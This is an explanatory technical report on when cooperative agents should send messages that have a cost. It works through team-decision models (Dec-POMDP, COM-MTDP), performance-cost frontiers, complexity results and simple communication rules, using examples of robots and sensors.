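# When agents should communicate if messages cost something

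## What messages cost and what they can gain

Agents working towards a common goal often see different parts of their situation. One robot can see that a corridor is blocked while another, two rooms away, is planning a route through it. Exchanging messages lets them act on more than any of them sees alone, but every message uses a resource such as radio energy, network capacity, time or a reader's attention. The study of costly communication is about when an agent should send a message, what the message should contain and who should receive it.

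Most of the theory concerns teams, whose members have no private interests. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, give every member the same utility function. Members then have no reason to lie or bargain, and their only problem is a lack of information. The value of an agent's action depends on what the others are doing and on facts that only they can see. Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein point out in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that an agent therefore cannot know what reward its own action will bring unless it knows the others' states.

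This idea of a team comes from economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak chose the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first. Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book on the theory defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). According to Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982), Marschak aimed to bring the cost of information explicitly into the study of how organisations allocate resources.

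### A load at one of two sites

Suppose two robots have to meet at a load that neither can lift alone. The load is at its usual site 90% of the time and at an unusual site otherwise. Only robot A can see where it is. Meeting at the right site earns a reward of 10, and any other outcome earns 0. Before they set off, A may send robot B a message, which subtracts *c* from their reward.

If A never sends, the best plan is for both to go to the usual site, which earns 9 on average. If A always reports the location, they always meet at the right place and earn 10 − *c*. In a third plan, A sends only when the load is at the unusual site, and B goes to the usual one unless it hears otherwise. The robots again meet every time, because B can infer from A's silence that the load is at the usual site. A sends a message only one time in ten, so this plan earns 10 − 0.1*c* on average.

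| Plan | Messages per round | Task reward | Net, *c* = 0.5 | Net, *c* = 4 | Net, *c* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always send | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 | −2 |
| Send only if unusual | 0.1 | 10 | 9.95 | 9.6 | 8.8 |

A designer who compared only the first two plans would give up on messages once the cost of each one exceeded 1. With the third plan, messages are worth sending until each one costs 10, which is the amount the team loses when B goes to the wrong site. The "always" plan has a lower limit because nine in ten of its messages don't change what B does.

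### What a message uses up

The price *c* can stand for different things. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, name three: the bandwidth a message takes, the risk of revealing information to competitors, and the computation needed to work out what to say. Energy matters most for small battery-powered devices, while time and attention are scarce in teams that work like an office. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated software teams made of language models, in which a chat message took 3 minutes, an email took drafting time plus a 9-minute delay, and a meeting took a 30-minute block. Language-model agents also use tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) explains that token use grows because later agents reread what earlier ones wrote.

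Some of these costs are hard to express as a number subtracted from the reward. Exposure to a rival depends on what the message contains and who overhears it, so a fixed penalty is only a rough approximation. Delay and mental burden change what the receiver knows when it has to act, and Pynadath and Tambe suggest modelling them in the step where the receiver updates its beliefs.

Whether the cost applies to each message or to its content matters as much as the size of the cost. In *Fundamental limits of remote estimation of autoregressive Markov processes under communication constraints*, Chakravorty and Mahajan (2015) consider a battery-powered transmitter that uses much more energy to switch on its radio than to send a longer packet. They therefore charge per message, and the sensor sends everything the receiver needs whenever it transmits. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective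 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead charges for content. A message has ten components, each active component costs 0.2 units of energy, and silence costs nothing.

An agent has no reason to shorten a message if every message costs the same, but if the cost depends on length, it may do better to send only part of what it knows. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, a robot can send another robot both of its own coordinates, just one of them, or only its distance from a landmark they both know. A shorter report is better if it costs less and leads to the same decision.

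The cost of communication also depends on how messages are counted. *Cost of Structural Learning Under Censored Feedback* (2026) counts a broadcast as one message however many agents hear it, whereas having every agent write to every other takes a number of messages that grows with the square of the team's size. If ten agents each share information with all the others, that takes ten broadcasts or ninety direct messages. In some of the models that Goldman and Zilberstein describe, each sender's transmission has its own cost. In others, the agents swap information whenever one of them starts an exchange, and the team incurs a single cost for the whole swap. Two systems that report the same "cost of communication" may therefore be counting different things, and comparing them means little until their costs are in the same units.

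### A price, a budget and the curve that joins them

Once the unit is settled, the team's objective is easy to write down. Let *R* be the task reward and *N* the number of messages. The team chooses its policy to maximise

E[*R*] − *c* · E[*N*],

the expected task reward minus the price times the expected number of messages. Pynadath and Tambe build the same split into their model: total reward is a task part plus a message part, and the message part is never positive. A message earns nothing by itself. Whatever it gains comes later, through actions that the receiver would not otherwise have taken.

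The alternative is to set a budget *B* and maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*N*] ≤ *B*. Team theory began closer to this form. Arrow describes it as assuming a fixed amount of communication in fixed channels, so that scarcity takes the place of a price. A budget suits a radio channel with a legal limit on its use or a battery that has to last for a set time, while a price suits a team whose messages draw on something it could use elsewhere.

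The performance-cost frontier connects the two forms. It is a curve showing the best task reward attainable at each amount of communication. For the two robots, the horizontal axis is messages per round and the vertical axis is task reward before any deduction for messages. Silence is at (0, 9), the selective plan at (0.1, 10) and constant reporting at (1, 10). Between the first two points, reward rises by 1 for an extra 0.1 messages per round, a slope of 10, and between the second and third the frontier is flat.

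The team should move right along this curve as long as the slope is greater than the price *c*, because each extra message then brings in more than it costs, and stop where the slope drops below *c*. At *c* = 4, the first stretch is worthwhile because its slope is 10, but the second is not, so the team should stop at the corner and use the selective plan. The same is true for any other price between 0 and 10. Above 10, the team should stay silent.

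Budgets can also pick out the points between corners. With a limit of 0.05 messages per round, A can toss a coin each time it finds the load at the unusual site and warn B only on heads, for an average task reward of 9.5. No price makes that policy the only best choice. At a price of exactly 10, silence, the selective plan and every mixture of the two all net 9, and at any other price one of the two pure plans beats the mixture. Luo and Pappas (2025) ran into this problem in *On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation*. They replaced a limit on how often a sensor could transmit with a charge per transmission, and then had to calibrate the charge. As the charge rises, the sensor transmits less and the receiver's estimates get worse, but both change in jumps, so even with the right charge the designer may still have to mix two neighbouring policies.

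A budget can also be too large. If the two robots may send 0.5 messages per round but need only a fifth of that, a designer who uses the full allowance gains nothing from the rest. Luo, Li and Pappas (2025), in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, object to budget-based design for this reason and propose computing the whole frontier, with its slope as the marginal value of communication. For a single sensor reporting to a single receiver, they prove that the frontier consists of straight segments that flatten as communication increases. A simple deterministic policy achieves each corner, and mixing the policies at two neighbouring corners gives every point between them.

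Chakravorty and Mahajan work through a more complex case than the two-site example. A sensor watches a counter that at each step goes up by one with probability 0.3, down by one with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays put. The receiver assumes that the counter hasn't changed since the last message. If the sensor reports every change, it sends in 60% of steps and the receiver is never wrong. If it waits until the receiver is off by two, it sends in 15% of steps and the average error is 0.5. If it waits until the receiver is off by three, it sends in about 7% of steps and the average error is 0.89.

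The first relaxation thus adds 0.5 units of error and saves 0.45 messages per step, a ratio of about 1.1. The second has a ratio of about 4.7, so each additional message reduces error by much less as the sensor sends more of them. The best policy changes at these two ratios. The sensor should report every change if a message costs less than 1.1 units of error, wait for a gap of two if it costs between 1.1 and 4.7, and wait longer if it costs more.

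The proofs for these curves cover one sender and one receiver. The general shape also holds for larger teams if the members can toss a shared coin before they start to choose between two joint policies, because the average reward and message count then lie on a straight line between those of the two policies. The curve is harder to compute for larger teams, however. For trained systems, researchers plot what their methods achieved. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), for example, plots success rate against bits per episode. A silent team had a success rate of 13.8%, and the paper's own method reached 38.8% with 800 bits, while full communication used 2,800. Such a plot gives a lower bound on the true frontier, since a better method might do as well with fewer bits.

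### States, beliefs and policies

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to each agent, the probabilities that joint actions lead from one state to another, the observations each agent may receive, and one reward for the whole team. "Partially observable" means that an agent's observations may not reveal the full state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations.

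Goldman and Zilberstein's running example is a pair of robots on a grid that have to meet as soon as possible. Each sees its own coordinates but not the other robot, and a move sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was. The state is the pair of positions. A local policy is a rule that takes the sequence of positions a robot has seen so far and returns its next move, and a joint policy is a set of local policies, one per robot. The agents can work out the joint policy together beforehand, when talking is easy, but they carry it out apart. (Finding the best joint policy is out of reach for all but small problems.)

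An agent's belief is the probability it gives to each possible state, given what it has seen and been told. In the two-site example, A is certain where the load is, while B gives 90% to the usual site and 10% to the other. The joint belief is the one the team would hold if its members pooled everything they had observed, which here is the same as A's belief. A message from A moves B's belief to the joint belief. Whether the message is worth sending depends on whether it would change what B does.

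When a model includes messages, each agent needs one policy for communicating and another for acting. Pynadath and Tambe describe the order of events within a single step. The agent first observes and updates its belief. Its communication policy then uses that belief to choose a message or silence. After receiving the other agents' messages, the agent updates its belief again, and its action policy chooses what to do. The agent therefore always has less information when it decides whether to send a message than when it decides how to act.

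### Tell, query and sync

Xuan and colleagues distinguish three types of communication by the direction in which information flows. An agent that *tells* sends its local state to another agent and learns nothing in return. An agent that *queries* obtains the other's local state without revealing its own. In a *sync*, which either agent can start, both learn the full state, and each knows that the other knows it. An agent whose equipment can only broadcast is limited to telling. In the simplest version of their model, every communication has the same fixed cost, and the empty message is free.

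How much the team can earn depends on which agent can start the communication. The selective plan works because A, who sees where the load is, also decides whether to send. If B could query but A could not tell, B could not pick out the mornings when asking would help, because its belief is the same 90 to 10 every morning. It could ask every time and earn 6, given that a message costs 4, or never ask and earn 9. The ability to tell is worth 0.6 to this team. Letting B ask would be better if B were the better judge of its own need. For example, if B's battery were flat on most days, A would waste its warnings on those days, whereas B could ask only when it was able to travel.

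A sync that A starts only when the load is at the unusual site earns the same 9.6 as telling if the message cost is deducted once per exchange, and 9.2 if it is deducted for each robot's transmission. B's half of the exchange adds nothing in this example because B has nothing to report. In longer tasks, exchanging information both ways helps a good deal. An agent that has only told, or only asked, must still reason about what the other has seen and concluded since they last spoke, and that reasoning draws on an ever longer history. After a sync, both agents start again from the same known state, and much of the earlier history no longer matters.

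## Formal models of communication with a price

To work out when an agent should send a message, a planner needs a model that includes messages and their costs. Pynadath and Tambe built one, the communicative multiagent team decision problem (COM-MTDP), by adding messages to a model of team decisions. The table lists its components and shows what each one is for the two robots that have to meet at a load.

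| Component | What it contains | In the two-site example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every combination of features the world can have | Load at the usual or the unusual site |
| Actions | What each agent can do to the world | Go to one site or the other |
| Messages | What each agent can send | A can name a site or stay silent |
| Transitions | The chance that a joint action leads from one state to another | None, since the task ends after one round |
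| Observations | What each agent can see | A sees the site, B sees nothing |
| Observation probabilities | The chance of each observation in each state | A is always right |
| Belief states | What each agent has seen and been told | B's holds only A's message or silence |
| Reward | One number per step for the whole team | 10 for meeting at the load, minus *c* if A sends |

Each step follows the order described earlier: observe, update, send, update again, act. If *s* is the state, *a* the joint action and *m* the messages, the reward for the step is

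*R*(*s*, *a*, *m*) = *F*(*s*, *a*) + *G*(*s*, *m*), with *G* ≤ 0.

*F* is the task reward and *G* is the charge for messages, which can vary with the state. The team looks for the communication policy and action policy that together give the highest expected total reward, after message charges, over a fixed number of steps.

Pynadath and Tambe assume perfect recall, meaning that agents remember everything they have seen and been told. A belief state is then a list of past observations and messages. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, point out that the update rule only lengthens this list, and that nobody had yet found a compact substitute for the list in teams.

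An agent needs to know the other agent's communication policy, as well as its own list, to work out probabilities. Suppose B hears nothing. If A never sends, B should still assign a 90% probability to the load being at the usual site. If A sends only when the load is at the unusual site, B can be certain that it is at the usual one, even though B's list is the same in both cases. The team therefore has to plan communication and action together.

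### Silence as a message that costs nothing

Goldman and Zilberstein (2003), in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, also treated sending a message as an explicit choice alongside acting. Their model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, extends the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages and a function that assigns a cost to each. The alphabet always includes a zero-cost null message for when an agent has nothing to transmit. Each agent bases its decisions on the last state that both agents knew and on what it has observed and received since then.

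Seuken and Zilberstein prove that the Dec-POMDP-Com and the COM-MTDP are equivalent, given perfect recall. Any problem that can be expressed in one model can be expressed in the other, and it is equally hard to solve in both. They prove the same for the versions of the two models without messages.

A model without messages can express as much as a model with them. Goldman and Zilberstein show how this works when agents exchange observations at a constant price. They add a switch to the state of the world. When the switch is on, an agent's action is to announce its latest observation. The only effects of this action are that the agents incur the price and the other agent receives the announcement as its next observation. The switch then turns off and the agents act as usual.

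The planner also has to decide which messages to include in the alphabet. Agents could send promises, instructions, or praise and blame. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that no message improves on an agent's latest observation if the team's pooled observations reveal the full state and every message costs the same. After exchanging observations, both agents know the state, and they worked out the joint policy beforehand, so an instruction would add nothing. The result fails if the price depends on content, because a cheaper partial report may then be enough.

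### What changes if messages are free

Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages cost nothing and every agent can send its whole observation, no combination of policies earns a team more than having every member report everything at every step and making the best use of those reports.

The proof compares this fully informed team with a second team whose members sometimes stay silent, report only part of what they see, or lie. Each member of the informed team has all the observations that the second team's members would have had, and knows their communication policy. It can therefore work out what messages they would have sent, what its own counterpart would have believed after receiving them, and what action that counterpart would have taken. If every member takes its counterpart's action at every step, the informed team behaves exactly as the second team would and earns the same reward,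 so its best policy must be at least as good.

In the two-site example, B could ignore A's reports and always go to the usual site. The team would then earn 9, the same as a team that never talks. Acting on the reports earns 10. The selective plan also earns 10 when *c* is zero, so constant reporting ties with it.

The theorem applies to the best policy under each arrangement. A team with a poorly chosen action policy may not do better when it receives more messages, and a later section covers cases in which it does worse. The proof also assumes that storing and processing messages is free.

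### How hard it is to find the best policy

The theorem matters for computation as well, because a team that shares everything can plan as if it were a single agent. To measure the difference, Pynadath and Tambe consider a yes-or-no question: is there a pair of policies that earns at least a given amount over a given number of steps? They place it in one of four complexity classes:

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of its description.
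- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time.
- **NEXP**: even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Every entry in the table below is complete for the class shown.

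| | Each agent sees the full state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave some doubt | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at any price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Messages make no difference in the outer columns, where the agents have nothing to tell each other because they either all see the full state or see nothing.

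In the middle columns, a team without messages needs a separate policy for each agent, and each policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. An agent with two possible observations can see 1,024 different sequences in ten steps. If it also has two possible actions, there are 2^1,024 ways to assign an action to each sequence, a number with 309 digits. How well each of these policies works depends on the other agent's policy.

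Free messages remove this difficulty, because all agents have the same information after each exchange. The team is then equivalent to a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. If the combined observations determine the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which is P-complete. Otherwise, it is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is PSPACE-complete. Better sensors can therefore make planning much easier for a team with free messages by moving the problem from the third column to the second. If messages have a price, the worst case stays at NEXP even with the better sensors.

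The middle row is no better than the top one because "any price" includes prices so high that no message is ever worth sending. A method that solves every problem with priced messages must therefore also solve every problem without messages. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every price makes a problem hard. Pynadath and Tambe note that the bottom row applies whenever reporting everything is still the best policy, even if messages aren't quite free. That condition is demanding, since in the two-site example constant reporting does worse than the selective plan at any price above zero.

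The table also doesn't show how well the team performs. Switching off all the sensors moves a problem from NEXP to NP, but the team would probably get less reward. P-complete problems can still be impractical to solve, since the time required grows with the number of states, and a world described by 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states.

### Independent agents that synchronise

Planning for some teams is easier than NEXP-complete even though their messages have a price. Goldman and Zilberstein consider agents that each control and observe their own part of the state, such as two robots on a grid that know their own positions and can't get in each other's way. Only the shared reward links the agents. They communicate by synchronising, at a fixed price per exchange. Finding the best joint policy is then NP-complete.

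The problem is easier because the robots can forget most of their past. A robot knows where it is, so its earlier positions don't help it predict where it might go next. It can't use them to infer anything about the other robot either, since the two move independently. To decide what to do, it needs only the last synchronised state, its own position and the time.

On a five-by-five grid there are 25 positions for each robot and 625 for the pair. Over 20 steps, a policy is a table with 625 × 25 × 20 = 312,500 entries. Recording when the last exchange took place would multiply this by at most 20. Without the shortcut, the policy would need an entry for every sequence of positions, up to 25^20 or about 9 × 10^27 before ruling out impossible jumps. The smaller table can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete, because even a one-off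 decision by two agents, one with two actions and the other with three, is NP-hard.

The problem is also NP-complete if the robots can't talk at all, so the lower complexity comes from their independence. Synchronisation preserves that independence by replacing everything the robots have told each other with a single known state. Goldman and Zilberstein left the study of messages that reveal only part of the state to later work. Independence fails in one of their examples, where both robots can push the same obstacle, so where one robot ends up depends on what the other does.

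### A coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

Even for independent agents, checking every pair of policies is infeasible. In *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem*, Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2021) planned more systematically, using the common-information method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis set out in 2013. Like the robots on the grid, their agents have independent local states, and either agent can start an exchange that reveals both states for a single charge.

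They first show that an agent loses nothing by forgetting its own past states and actions. Whatever fixed policy one agent follows, the other faces a single-agent problem in which its current state and the shared history contain everything relevant.

Following that method, they plan from the point of view of an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both agents know, namely the states they have exchanged and their past decisions about whether to communicate. Because the coordinator can't see the agents' current states, it gives each agent a rule for whether to send in each possible local state. After any exchange, it gives each agent a second rule that assigns an action to every local state. Each agent applies these rules to its own state.

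In the two-site example, the coordinator can choose among four sending rules for A. At a price of 4, never sending earns 9 and always sending earns 6. Sending only when the load is at the usual site earns 6.4, and sending only when it is at the unusual site earns 9.6. The coordinator therefore chooses the last rule. If A then stays silent, the coordinator is certain that the load is at the usual site, because it knows A's rule.

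In practice, no one has to act as the coordinator. Its choices depend only on shared information, so the agents can solve its problem beforehand. Each agent can then track the coordinator's belief on its own and arrive at the same rules.

The calculation works backwards from the last step. Let π be the coordinator's belief about the agents' states. Let *V*(*t*, π) be the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards just before the agents decide whether to send, and *W*(*t*, π) the same quantity just before they act. Then

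*V*(*t*, π) = minimum over sending rules of [*c* · P(exchange) + expected *W*(*t*, new π)],

*W*(*t*, π) = minimum over action rules of [expected task cost + *V*(*t* + 1, next π)].

If the agents exchange their states, the new π gives both states with certainty. If they stay silent, the coordinator rules out every state in which an agent would have sent a message, so the calculation directly accounts for the value of silence. After the agents act, the coordinator updates π for the ways their states may have changed.

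Sudhakara and colleagues tested the method on two defenders, each protecting one site. A safe site comes under attack with probability 0.3 at each step, and a defence succeeds with probability 0.6. The team loses 20 in each step when at least one site is under attack, and a further 150 if both defenders act at once. The table shows the total expected loss, with later losses counting for less.

| Price per exchange | Best policy | Never exchange | Always exchange |
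|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

Each unit of price adds about 10.3 to the cost of always exchanging but, up to a price of 4, only 2.6 to the cost of the best policy, which therefore uses about a quarter as many exchanges. Excluding the charge for exchanges, both policies have a task cost of about 105.86, so the other three-quarters of the exchanges gain the defenders nothing. Always exchanging stops being worthwhile at a price of about 1.4, while the best policy would remain worthwhile up to about 5.6 if its cost kept rising at the same rate.

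In a second set of runs, one site is attacked more often than the other. At a price of zero, constant exchange costs 452.87 and the best policy costs 452.18, although the free-communication theorem implies they should be equal. The gap is far larger than the stated solver error of 0.001, so small differences in these runs don't mean much.

The method's main limitation is the number of rules. A robot with 25 possible positions and five moves has 5^25 action rules, or about 3 × 10^17, and the coordinator has to choose one for each robot at every step. The solver Sudhakara and colleagues used works only when there are few rules.

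### Agents that affect one another

In many teams, the agents' local states are not independent. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) extends the common-information approach to agents that can influence each other. Some information may reach everyone automatically, and the agents choose what else to share at a price. Each step splits in two, as with Goldman and Zilberstein's switch. The agents pay for messages in the first half and receive the task reward in the second.

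Liu and colleagues find that the problem can remain hard even if the agents' pooled observations are quite informative. It is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, when one agent's actions can affect another who doesn't know what the first one knew. The agents could fix this by sharing enough information, but a high price on messages can prevent them from doing so.

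The problem becomes easier if each agent learns through automatic sharing what the agents who influence it knew. Under some further conditions, Liu and colleagues give algorithms that solve several examples in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. One condition is that an agent must use only information that everyone has to decide whether to send a message, although the message itself can contain private information. If the decision may also depend on private information, finding the best policy is NP-hard again.

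That condition rules out a lot of useful behaviour. In the usual version of the model, a communication action names the items to share. Robot A would have to either always or never report the load's location, because the choice can't depend on where the load is. At a price of 4, its best option would be to stay silent and earn 9, compared with 9.6 for the selective plan.

### Limits on how often agents may send

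A designer may want to limit how often agents communicate as well as charge them for it. Sudhakara and colleagues allow limits on the minimum time between attempts, the maximum time between attempts, and the total number of attempts for the task. The coordinator counts the time since the last attempt and the number of attempts so far. If the last attempt was too recent or no attempts are left, the only sending rule available is to stay silent in every state. If the agents have been silent for the maximum time, they must send regardless of their states. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with the counters tracked alongside the coordinator's belief.

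These limits apply to every run, whereas the budgets in the previous section limited the average number of messages. The team therefore doesn't need to choose randomly between two policies to use up its allowance.

A limit on the total number of messages also gives each one an implicit price, because a message sent now isn't available later. Suppose the two robots face two rounds and A may send only one message, at no charge. Saving the message for the second round is worth 1, the difference between earning 10 and earning 9. If the load in the first round is worth 10 and is at the unusual site, A should report it. If that load is worth only 0.5, A should stay silent and save the message.

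### Lost, late and misread messages

Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and without errors, and that everyone knows this. Goldman and Zilberstein also assume no delay, and their agents share a language from the start. These assumptions are most reasonable for a team whose members planned together and have a good connection.

*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) includes lost messages in its main model. Each attempt to communicate fails with some probability, and the team is charged for it either way. The probability can change over time, for example as a radio link improves and worsens, as long as both agents know the current condition of the link. The coordinator also tracks that condition and can tell the agents to wait for the link to improve.

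However, Sudhakara and colleagues assume that both agents know whether an agent tried to communicate, even if the message is lost. In the two-site example, if A tries to send only when the load is at the unusual site, B learns the location from the attempt alone. The team therefore still earns 9.6 at a price of 4, however unreliable the link is.

On many real links, B couldn't tell a lost message from silence, so B would go to the wrong site whenever A's message was lost. If messages are lost with probability *p*, the team earns 10 − *p* − 0.1*c* on average. With one message in five lost and a price of 4, the team earns 9.4. At that loss rate, the highest price at which sending is worthwhile falls from 10 to 8. B could send an acknowledgement, but as Goldman and Zilberstein note, that may add a cost of its own.

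Under the selective plan, A sends a message on only one morning in ten, but if messages are delayed, B has to wait every morning before it can treat silence as meaningful. If waiting lowers the team's payoff by *w*, the team earns 10 − *w* − 0.1*c*. At a message price *c* of 4, the plan is better than never sending only if *w* is less than 0.6. Pynadath and Tambe's complexity results still hold with delay or noise only if the belief update that represents them takes polynomial time.

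The agents also have to agree on what silence means. Suppose A reports only the unusual site, but B believes that A reports only the usual one. B then goes to the unusual site whenever it hears nothing, and the robots meet only on the one morning in ten when A names the site. At a price of 4, they earn 0.6 on average, compared with 9 if A never sent anything and B knew it.

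## Simple rules and how they fare as messages become dearer

Finding the best communication policy is infeasible for most teams, so designers often give agents a simple rule instead. The five rules below need little computation during the task.

| Rule | When an agent sends |
|---|---|
| Always send | At every step |
| Never send | At no step |
| Report a broken plan | When progress falls short of what the team planned |
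| Report a reached goal | When it first knows that the team has achieved its goal |
| Weigh the risk | When the expected cost of miscoordination is higher than the message price |

Only the last rule takes the price into account. A team using any of the others sends the same number of messages on average whatever they cost, so its net reward falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose one rule earns a task reward of *R*₁ with *N*₁ messages, and a quieter rule earns *R*₂ with *N*₂ messages. Their lines cross at a price of

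*c*\* = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*N*₁ − *N*₂).

Below that message cost, the rule that sends more messages does better. In the two-site example, the threshold is 1, and above it never reporting does better than always reporting.

### Two robots on a grid

Xuan and colleagues looked for such crossings in a simulated meeting task. Two robots start in opposite corners of a 4 by 4 grid, and each knows where the other starts. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A move sometimes fails, leaving the robot where it was or in the wrong cell. The robots earn a reward if they meet before a deadline, and the reward shrinks by a constant factor with each step. Either robot can start a sync at a fixed cost.

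The robots make many redundant exchanges if they synchronise at every step, but they rarely meet if they move at random without communicating. Xuan and colleagues compared two rules between these extremes.

Under "no news is good news", the robots head for the midpoint of a shortest path between them. A robot stays silent as long as each step brings it closer to that point. If a step doesn't, the robot starts a sync and the two choose a new midpoint. For example, the robots might plan to meet in the top right corner, but the one starting at the top left slips downwards on its first move. After a sync, they might choose a cell nearer the middle of the grid.

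Under "silent commitment", the robots choose a midpoint at the start and never communicate. A robot that slips off course still tries to reach the original meeting point.

When messages are free, "no news is good news" earns more than silent commitment. Its reward falls as messages cost more, while the reward for silent commitment stays the same, so silent commitment overtakes it within the tested range of costs, 0 to 5. This happens at a lower cost when 96% of moves succeed than when 80% do. Xuan and colleagues explain that messages have less uncertainty to remove when robots move reliably.

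That is only part of the explanation, because reliable robots also send fewer messages. Each robot is three moves from the meeting point, and all six moves succeed 78% of the time if the robots are 96% reliable, but only 26% of the time if they are 80% reliable. For the curves to cross sooner, the gain from communicating must shrink by more than the number of messages does. The gain probably shrinks this much because a robot can often make up for a single slip on its own, whereas after several slips the original midpoint may be a poor place to meet. The choice of rule also matters less for reliable robots. All the plotted rewards lie between 87.6 and 89 at 96% reliability, and between 68 and 75 at 80%.

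Whether silent commitment or "no news is good news" does better depends on the deadline. With three steps, one stuck robot is enough to prevent a meeting, so a new plan comes too late and silent commitment does slightly better. With a little more time, a new plan can still make the meeting happen, and "no news is good news" does better. With six steps, robots that keep to the first plan usually have time to recover by themselves, so the two rules again perform similarly if a late meeting is worth nearly as much as an early one. When each message costs 5 and movement is unreliable, the rules are about equal with a five-step deadline, and silent commitment is better with a six-step one.

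Faster discounting also favours silence if messages have a cost, because the cost stays fixed while the value of a later reward shrinks. A reward collected after three steps keeps 86% of its value if the discount factor is 0.95 per step, but only 17% if it is 0.55. Xuan and colleagues conclude that agents under time pressure should communicate early.

More uncertainty doesn't always make messages more valuable, however. *Computing effective communication policies in multiagent systems* (Chakraborty and Sen, 2007) compares silence with a greedy rule that ignores the chance to communicate again later. The agents have at most nine steps to meet on a 7 by 7 grid, with a reward of 10,000 for meeting and a cost of 5 per message. The last column below shows the results of applying the crossing formula to the paper's data.

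| Chance that a move succeeds | Average reward, silence | Average reward, greedy rule | Messages, greedy rule | Price at which the two would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2,365 | 3,952 | 2.8 | about 570 |
| 60% | 2,221 | 3,751 | 2.7 | about 560 |
| 55% | 713 | 950 | 2.4 | about 100 |
| 50% | 103 | 283 | 2.1 | about 90 |

The robots start twelve moves apart and can attempt eighteen moves in total. Even with perfect coordination, they would have a 55% chance of covering that distance in time if each attempt had a 65% chance of success, and a 12% chance if each had a 50% chance. So messages are worth little both when the first plan nearly always works and when no plan is likely to work.

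The individual figures are noisy because each is an average of only 100 runs, and a single meeting adds about 100 to that average. At 60% reliability, Chakraborty and Sen's look-ahead method averaged 4,152 in one comparison and 2,718 in another with the same settings.

Rules based on midpoints also don't carry over easily to other tasks. Xuan and Lesser (2001), in *Multi-Agent Policies*, call these early rules domain-specific and suggest starting from a plan written for a team that sees everything. An agent can then stay silent as long as the plan gives it the same next action in every situation it considers possible.

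### Telling teammates that a goal has been reached

In many tasks, one agent learns that a goal has been reached, or can't be, while its teammates keep working towards it. In *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* (1993), Jennings describes this problem in software agents that located faults in an electricity network and diagnosed problems in a particle accelerator. Agents kept doing work that a teammate knew was obsolete, or waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned.

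Jennings's solution built on the theory of joint intentions, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed to describe what commits a group to acting together. Tambe sets out its conditions in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). The members all want to achieve the goal and mutually believe that they haven't yet done so. A belief is mutual if everyone holds it, everyone believes that everyone holds it, and so on. If one member privately discovers that the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters, it must make this a mutual belief.

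Jennings extended this commitment to the agreed plan as well as the goal. An agent that stops pursuing either one must tell its teammates, since they may not be able to detect the problem themselves. In experiments, teams that followed this rule needed negligible extra processing and acted much more coherently than teams whose members dropped out silently, especially in unpredictable environments.

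Those experiments support keeping teammates informed if messages cost little. But Pynadath and Tambe point out that joint intentions theory ignores the cost of reaching mutual belief. To examine that cost, they turned part of Jennings's approach into a communication policy, which this report calls the Jennings rule. Under this rule, an agent announces that the team has achieved its goal as soon as it knows.

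### Weighing the risk of miscoordination

Tambe took the cost of messages into account in STEAM, a general set of teamwork rules for software agents. It grew out of work on simulated helicopter pilots, whose hand-written coordination plans kept failing. In one run, a commander flew home after a battle without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and its teammates waited indefinitely for its report.

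A STEAM agent that learns something relevant to a shared goal compares two options. Let *B* be the benefit of ending the joint activity together, τ the probability that some teammates don't already know the fact, and *L* the loss if they don't find out in time. Sending a message is worth *B* − *c*, and staying silent is worth *B* − τ*L* on average. The agent should therefore send a message if

τ · *L* > *c*.

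In the two-site example, τ is 1 and *L* is 10 when the load is at the unusual site, so the condition gives the selective plan's price limit of 10. Tambe's helicopter pilots don't announce a waypoint in clear weather, because the others have probably seen it and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, which the others have probably seen too, because a mistake would do serious harm.

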